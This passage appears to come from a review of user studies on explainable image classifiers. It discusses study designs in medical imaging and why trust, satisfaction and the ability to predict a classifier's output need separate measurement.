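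Comparing a program's prediction alone with the same prediction plus an explanation separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, graded photographs of the retina unaided, then with the program's prediction, then with both the prediction and boxes around the evidence. The order of the tasks could still have affected the results. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* used two groups of participants to study the diagnosis of genetic syndromes from faces. All participants first made a diagnosis unaided and then saw the program's prediction, but only one group also saw saliency maps. This design controls for the effects of both seeing the prediction and looking at the face a second time.

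There is less evidence on how doctors use counterfactual images. In *MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024), two medical experts replaced parts of a heart scan with the same parts from other patients to see whether the classifier's answer changed. They found this helpful for checking the classifier against medical knowledge, but doubted that the combined hearts were clinically plausible, because the parts of a real heart depend on one another.

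### Why satisfaction, trust and prediction need separate results

Satisfaction is a person's opinion of an explanation, and trust is their willingness to rely on the classifier. People can have both without knowing how the classifier behaves, which is what a prediction task tests. In Mertes and colleagues' experiment, people who saw LIME maps trusted the classifier about as much as those who saw counterfactual images, but were much worse at predicting what it would do. Averaging the trust and prediction scores would have hidden that the LIME group's trust had little basis.

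Higher trust isn't always an improvement. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a fall in trust as a success because their classifier was bad. Mertes and colleagues counted a rise in trust as a success, although their classifier was wrong on half of the X-rays they showed. Their participants learned the classifier's answers but apparently not the true diagnoses, so they had no good way to tell whether it deserved their trust.

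People's sense of their understanding is unreliable too. Kim and colleagues' participants rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, but at 3.5 after seeing their results. They also valued explanations that had helped them little. On average, they would choose a classifier without explanations over one with them only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate, or 10.9 points where mistakes would be dangerous.

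The names of the measures can add to the confusion. Akula and colleagues call it "justified trust" when people correctly predict what the classifier will do. But when asked directly how much they trusted the classifier, people who had seen Grad-CAM gave lower ratings than those who had seen no explanations, even though they predicted it at least as well. Sixt and colleagues did not ask whether a classifier was fit for use, because people in their pilot studies had approved classifiers that they knew to be biased.

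Predicting a classifier's output is also different from noticing its mistakes. For the misclassified birds in Kim and colleagues' second task, 53.6% of answers correctly identified the class the network had chosen, about twice the share that identified the bird's true class.
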